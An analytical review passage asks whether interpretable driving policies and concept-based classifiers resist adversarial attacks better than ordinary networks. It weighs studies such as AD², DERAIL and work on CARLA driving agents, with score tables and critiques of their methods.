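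Correcting an explanation does not necessarily improve the driving. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), a language model produces statements about the scene, such as whether the light is red, and a separate check uses them to correct the output of a planner that stays unchanged. Further training on the language model's most common errors made its statements about lights, stop lines and distant vehicles more accurate. But on a hard NAVSIM test, the check raised the driving score by 2.4 points before this training and by only 1.2 points after it.

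## Is a policy that can be explained harder to break?

Kuutti and colleagues made a policy crash less often without learning why it had crashed. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common belief about AI in high-stakes uses, that a policy becomes harder to break once people can explain it. The car industry tends to assume a trade-off instead, which Atakishiyev and colleagues describe as a choice between modular systems, which people can explain, and end-to-end systems, which perform better. They argue that explanations can make end-to-end driving safer too.

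### Removing the shortcuts that explanations reveal

If an explanation reveals a shortcut, engineers can remove it so that attackers can no longer exploit it. In the planner GTRS, for example, breaking the link between unit 58 (the "car ahead" unit) and the traffic-light score would remove one way to make the planner misjudge a red light.

Motzkus and Bernhard's edited GTRS and Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's more readable TCP both scored better than the originals. These results seem to support this argument, but neither study attacked its improved policy or traced the gain to a shortcut that someone had identified and removed.

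An attacker needs only one weakness. PlanT 2.0 relied on cones, its own heading and the speed limit, so fixing two of these dependencies would still leave the third to exploit.

### Does a narrow layer keep attacks out?

A concept layer reduces an image to a short list of named values. If an attacker alters only details that affect none of those values, the decision cannot change, so the layer might work as a filter.

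Some of the best evidence that explainable models are harder to break comes from music. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) tested networks that rate recordings for eight emotional qualities, such as sadness and tension. Their interpretable network first estimates seven musical properties, including dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and calculates the emotions from those seven numbers alone. The researchers altered the recordings very slightly to make the ratings as wrong as possible. The interpretable network withstood this better than ordinary networks, and about as well as networks trained on altered recordings, which take more computation to train.

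One of the ordinary networks had the same seven-number layer but was not trained to match musicians' ratings of the seven properties, so the layer's small size alone cannot explain the readable network's advantage. More training data might, because the readable network could learn from 5,000 snippets and the ordinary ones from only 360 excerpts. Training an ordinary network on the same 5,000 snippets, but on a different task, would help show whether the named properties mattered.

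A weak attack can also make a narrow layer look more protective than it is. Many attacks follow the network's gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would alter the output. If the gradient points in unhelpful directions, the attack fails even when a harmful change exists. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, studied networks that learn a compressed summary of their input. Such networks had outperformed networks trained against attacks in earlier tests. Korshunova and colleagues found signs that these results were due to misleading gradients, and concluded that the tests had overestimated the networks' robustness. Hoedt and colleagues' attack also follows gradients, so their result would be more convincing if an attack that does not use gradients confirmed it.

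### Why robust networks look more readable

The evidence that robustness makes a network easier to interpret is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. The gradient can serve as a heat map of the pixels that matter most, but for an ordinary image network this map looks like noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, shows that the map follows recognisable shapes much more closely when the same type of network is trained on images altered to fool it.

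A simplified case suggests why. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results, and that 9,900 background pixels each have a weight of 0.01. Changing each of these pixels by 0.01 in the worst direction would be unnoticeable, but it would move the score by 9,900 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.99. Training against such attacks pushes the background weights towards zero. The weights are also this classifier's gradient, so the training removes both the weakness and the speckle in the heat map.

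*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) credits Tsipras and colleagues (2018) and Santurkar and colleagues (2019) with first finding that changing a picture in the direction that raises a robust network's score for a class gives the picture visible features of that class. With an ordinary network, the result is only a grainy version of the original. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect in networks made robust by a different method, which combines the answers for many noisy copies of the input. According to *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), training against attacks keeps the gradients closer to realistic pictures, but more readable gradients went with lower accuracy.

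In these experiments, researchers made the networks robust and the networks became readable as a result, so the results do not show that a readable network is robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* reports a counterexample in which networks trained against only weak attacks had readable gradients but were not highly robust.

Some evidence links interpretable gradients to adversarial robustness. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), penalizing networks' gradients during training made the networks more robust and seemed to make the gradients easier to interpret. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers to have gradients that match human perception. The classifiers became significantly more robust, and a closer match brought a larger gain.

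For gradients, then, causation can run both ways. This may not hold for other kinds of explanation, because a policy with named concepts or written reasons can still have gradients that look like noise. All of these gradient experiments used classifiers, not driving policies.

### A correct explanation of a car that does not brake

The cause named in a faithful explanation may itself be an error. Suppose a car brakes whenever its reading for "pedestrian ahead" exceeds 0.5. Someone is crossing the road, and the reading is 0.9. An attacker then alters the image, the reading drops to 0.3 and the car drives on. The log correctly records that the car didn't brake because the reading was below the threshold. This explanation is faithful, since restoring the reading to 0.9 would have made the car brake, but it does not protect the pedestrian.

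The same can happen to the planner in the van example. Raising the wide path's estimated chance of avoiding a collision from 0.40 to 0.73 would be enough to make the car pull out. An auditor could later find the false 0.73 in the log, which would help diagnose the failure but would not protect the cyclist.

The size of the alteration an attacker needs depends on how strongly the reading reacts to the picture. If a change to the picture can never move the reading by more than L times the size of the change, then

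size of the alteration ≥ change in the reading / L

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) uses this bound to relate changes in concepts to changes in pictures. The bound depends on L, which does not change when a reading is named "pedestrian ahead". To lower that reading from 0.9 to 0.5, a change of 0.4, an attacker must alter the picture by at least 0.2 if L is 2. If L is 200, the bound rules out only alterations smaller than 0.002.

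Labelling a value inside the policy lets engineers write a check on it. If the pedestrian reading shows nobody in the road but the laser data still show a person there, a separate program could detect the conflict and brake. Such a rule would be much harder to write for an unlabelled number. However, the protection would come from the second sensor and the rule, so displaying the reading would not be enough to provide it.

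### Concepts and explanations as targets

Critics also argue that a concept layer gives attackers a new target. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) reports attacks that removed concepts from a network's predictions or added extra ones, and a defence based on training against such attacks. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) says that attackers can alter either the input or the concept values, and that the concept values are even more susceptible. For cars, attacks through the input are the more important threat, because someone who could overwrite concept values inside the car's computer could probably overwrite the steering command as well.

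Sridhar proposes a training method to protect the concept layer and tests it on 15 species of bird. The paper measures the smallest change in the concept values that changes the predicted species. It reports that the new method raised this distance from 0.46 to more than 4,200, while accuracy stayed within 2.2% of the original. The larger figure cannot be a true minimum. Each of the 312 concepts runs from 0 to 1, so two lists of concept values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart, and replacing a bird's list with one that the network assigns to another species would always change the prediction. The measurement must have failed, so the reported increase is not evidence of how much safer the layer became.

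Attackers can also manipulate the explanation without changing the decision. Sridhar cites earlier work on manipulating gradient heat maps and two widely used explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of sparse autoencoders by Aaron Li and colleagues as evidence that highly interpretable representations can still be fragile.

This matters for audits because a company might want to hide a fault. If it could make a heat map highlight a cyclist instead of a shadow without changing the car's plan, an auditor who did not also edit the scene might miss the car's reliance on the shadow.

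### Attacks on driving policies

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on two end-to-end policies in CARLA. One was InterFuser, which its designers presented as interpretable, and the other was TransFuser, the forerunner of TransFuser++. The attacks disturbed only the camera images, by blurring them, adding coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference, or making faint changes that suggest objects that are not there. The researchers varied the strength or frequency of each disturbance, and the table shows the average driving score across these settings.

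| Disturbance | Settings | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100.0 | 74.2 |
| Blur | 3 | 18.0 | 32.5 |
| False objects | 6 | 28.6 | 51.5 |
| Interference | 9 | 44.4 | 68.3 |

Constant blur did the most damage, cutting TransFuser's score by more than 99%, to 0.13, and InterFuser's by about 98%, to 1.47. InterFuser's interpretable design therefore did not make it safe from attack.

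InterFuser lost less than TransFuser in all three categories. Sahu and colleagues credit its safety controller, which limits the actions the network can take. If the controller relies on the network's readable outputs, readability may have helped indirectly. But InterFuser also drove so cautiously that it ran out of time on the undisturbed route, and slower driving alone may have prevented some collisions.

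The test is too small to settle which policy is more robust. It used a single route of 1,130 metres, and InterFuser scored 100 in three of the nine interference settings, higher than its score with clean images. Interference is unlikely to have improved its driving, so chance differences between runs probably had a large effect.

Sahu and colleagues also built a defence that does not need access to the policy's internals. Their detector compares images from three cameras at two successive moments, and correctly classified all 4,450 test examples. Those examples contained the same kinds of disturbance as its training data, and the researchers did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

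An attacker who knows the policy in detail can do a lot of damage with changes people would hardly notice. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) gave their attack, DERAIL, full access to four planners that score candidate paths. DERAIL changed colour values in the front camera's image by at most about 3% to make the planner prefer an unsafe path.

| Planner | Scoring | NAVSIM score before | NAVSIM score after | Collisions before | Collisions after |
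|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | One score | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | One score | 0.78 | 0.16 | 11.3% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | Several named scores | 0.83 | 0.22 | 9.5% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | Several named scores | 0.83 | 0.50 | 7.9% | 25.8% |

Bouzidi and colleagues link GTRS-Dense's named safety scores, which include collision risk and staying on the drivable road, to its greater resistance. But GTRS-Aug has the same kind of scores, and its total fell by 73%, compared with 60% for DiffusionDrive, which has only one score. GTRS-Dense also chooses among 16,384 paths, twice as many as GTRS-Aug, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the named scores. None of the four planners had a separate program to check the chosen path, and the researchers suggest adding one.

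Readable input did not prevent large errors either. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave three policies the same 97 numbers, which describe the car, its lane and up to ten nearby road users. Two of the policies, a simple network and a transformer, learned by imitation. The third used inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the goals behind expert driving. All three ran on a test car at junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, but did not steer it.

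Before the attack, planned paths ended less than 8 centimetres from the correct position on average. The table shows this error, in metres, under the stronger of two attacks.

| Junction | Simple network | Transformer | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.30 | 6.80 | 5.85 |
| 2 | 7.99 | 5.36 | 7.97 |
| 3 | 5.88 | 6.81 | 5.27 |

Each policy did best at one junction, so no design was clearly more robust. The transformer treats every road user as a separate item, much as PlanT 2.0 does, but this gave no consistent advantage. All three policies had readable input, so the study cannot show whether it helps.

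The attack may also be unrealistically strong. It could change every number by up to 0.05, whatever the number stood for. That would shift a vehicle's position by only 5 centimetres, but if the lane's curvature is in the usual units, it would turn a straight road into a bend with a 20-metre radius.

### What the rest of the car does

A car can avoid crashing even when its network is fooled. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) put specially designed patterns on simulated roads and tested three open-source driving systems from CARLA's public leaderboard: TCP, NEAT and Rails. The patterns made all three cars stop.

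Steering a car off course was much harder. TCP's network aimed left, as the researchers intended, but the car stayed in its lane. A hand-written rule compares the network's planned direction with the next GPS point on the route and overrides the network if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the car left its lane. NEAT still turned correctly with its rules switched off, probably because of its controller.

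Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rules make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in one simulated town. The rules did not protect against stopping attacks, and earlier research found that such rules can cause errors in ordinary driving.

The GPS rule is easy to read, and the researchers could confirm what it does by switching it off. But it protected the car because it used information the attacker could not change. An unreadable program with the same information might have protected the car just as well.

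### Does openness help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing the details of a policy can help both attackers and defenders. Wong and colleagues assume that the attacker has downloaded the network's weights from a public site, and DERAIL also needs full access. Keeping the weights secret would make these attacks harder but would not stop all attacks. In the *AD²* tests, the attacker caused nearly total failure even though it could neither inspect the policies nor try out inputs on them.

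Practical limits on the attacker can matter as much as secrecy. Bouzidi and colleagues also tested an attack that put a single fixed pattern on surrounding vehicles instead of altering each image separately. The attacker still had full access to the planner, but DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose only to 13.6%, compared with 38.4% in the main test.

Openness helped defenders in Wong and colleagues' study because they could read TCP's code, switch off its rules and find out what had protected the car. The same knowledge might help an attacker get around the rules, and the researchers recommend studying that possibility. None of these studies gave attackers and defenders the same information and measured which side gained more.

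Openness is also different from explainability. A company can publish the weights of a network that nobody understands, or keep them private and still give investigators a readable log.

### What a fair test would hold constant

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) shows how an uncontrolled difference can make readable policies look more robust. Earlier researchers had trained short, readable programs and neural networks to drive in a racing simulator. On new tracks, the programs finished and the networks crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks were driving too fast. On one training track, the networks took 54 seconds a lap and the programs took 61.

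The researchers halved the reward for forward speed and retrained the networks, which then took 77 seconds on the training track. Of the 13 networks that learned to finish this track, 76% also finished one new track and 69% finished another. Only four networks learned to finish a harder training track, but all four also finished both new tracks paired with it. Slower driving was therefore enough to remove most of the gap between the networks and the programs. The programs may still have had some advantage, since they finished the new tracks without slowing to 77 seconds on the training track.

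Which type of policy seems harder to break can also depend on the measure. In a parking task from the same study, the readable programs' success rate fell from 26% to 16% when the spaces became tighter, while the networks' rate fell from 86% to 18%. The programs' rate fell less, but the networks still succeeded slightly more often in the tighter spaces.

A fair test would compare two policies that differ only in whether people can read them. Both would need the same training data, sensors, network size, controller and safety rules, and would have to drive equally well and cautiously before the attack. The attackers would get the same access and computing time for each policy and could target the readable layer, since an attack designed for ordinary networks might miss a weakness there.

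Zhang and colleagues come closest to this, although they tested image classifiers. They built two classifiers on the same trained image network, an ordinary one and one that decides from named concepts. They tested both on the same artificial pictures, using only those on which the two initially agreed. Some tests gradually changed the whole picture, while others switched named properties on or off.

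With random changes to pictures of birds, the concept classifier changed its answer more often than the ordinary one at every strength of change, but only one of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Against deliberate attacks, the concept classifier was better at resisting gradual changes but worse at resisting switched properties.

Because an attack can miss a weakness, Zhang and colleagues also calculated guarantees. They added random noise many times and counted the answers. If the most common answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, the most common answer stays the same for any gradual change no larger than

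R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the spread of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.1, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, then R is about 0.13, measured in the image generator's internal code. On the bird pictures, the ordinary classifier generally had the larger guaranteed range. This does not contradict the result of the attacks, because the guarantee applies to the combined answer over many noisy copies, but it means neither classifier is clearly harder to break.

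The number of concepts also affected the ranking. In a test with ten classes of common objects and animals, the researchers switched many properties at once. The concept classifier changed fewer of its answers than the ordinary one with 27 concepts (9.29% versus 9.42%), but more with 36 (3.11% versus 2.65%).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a concept layer shifts a network's sensitivity from one kind of change to another without reducing it overall. They think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) measured final answers and found that concept layers improved robustness, while *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* showed that the concepts themselves were easy to attack.

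None of the driving studies meets this standard, but suitable pairs of policies already exist. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn changed TCP's training and kept its architecture, and CW-Net shares its frozen features with Motional's original planner. Researchers could match the speeds of the two policies in each pair and then attack both. For CW-Net, they could add a third version whose concept layer has the same width but no named concepts, much as Hoedt and colleagues did. If only the version with named concepts resisted the attacks, that would be good evidence that the names helped. If the unnamed version resisted them equally well, the narrow layer would be the more likely explanation.
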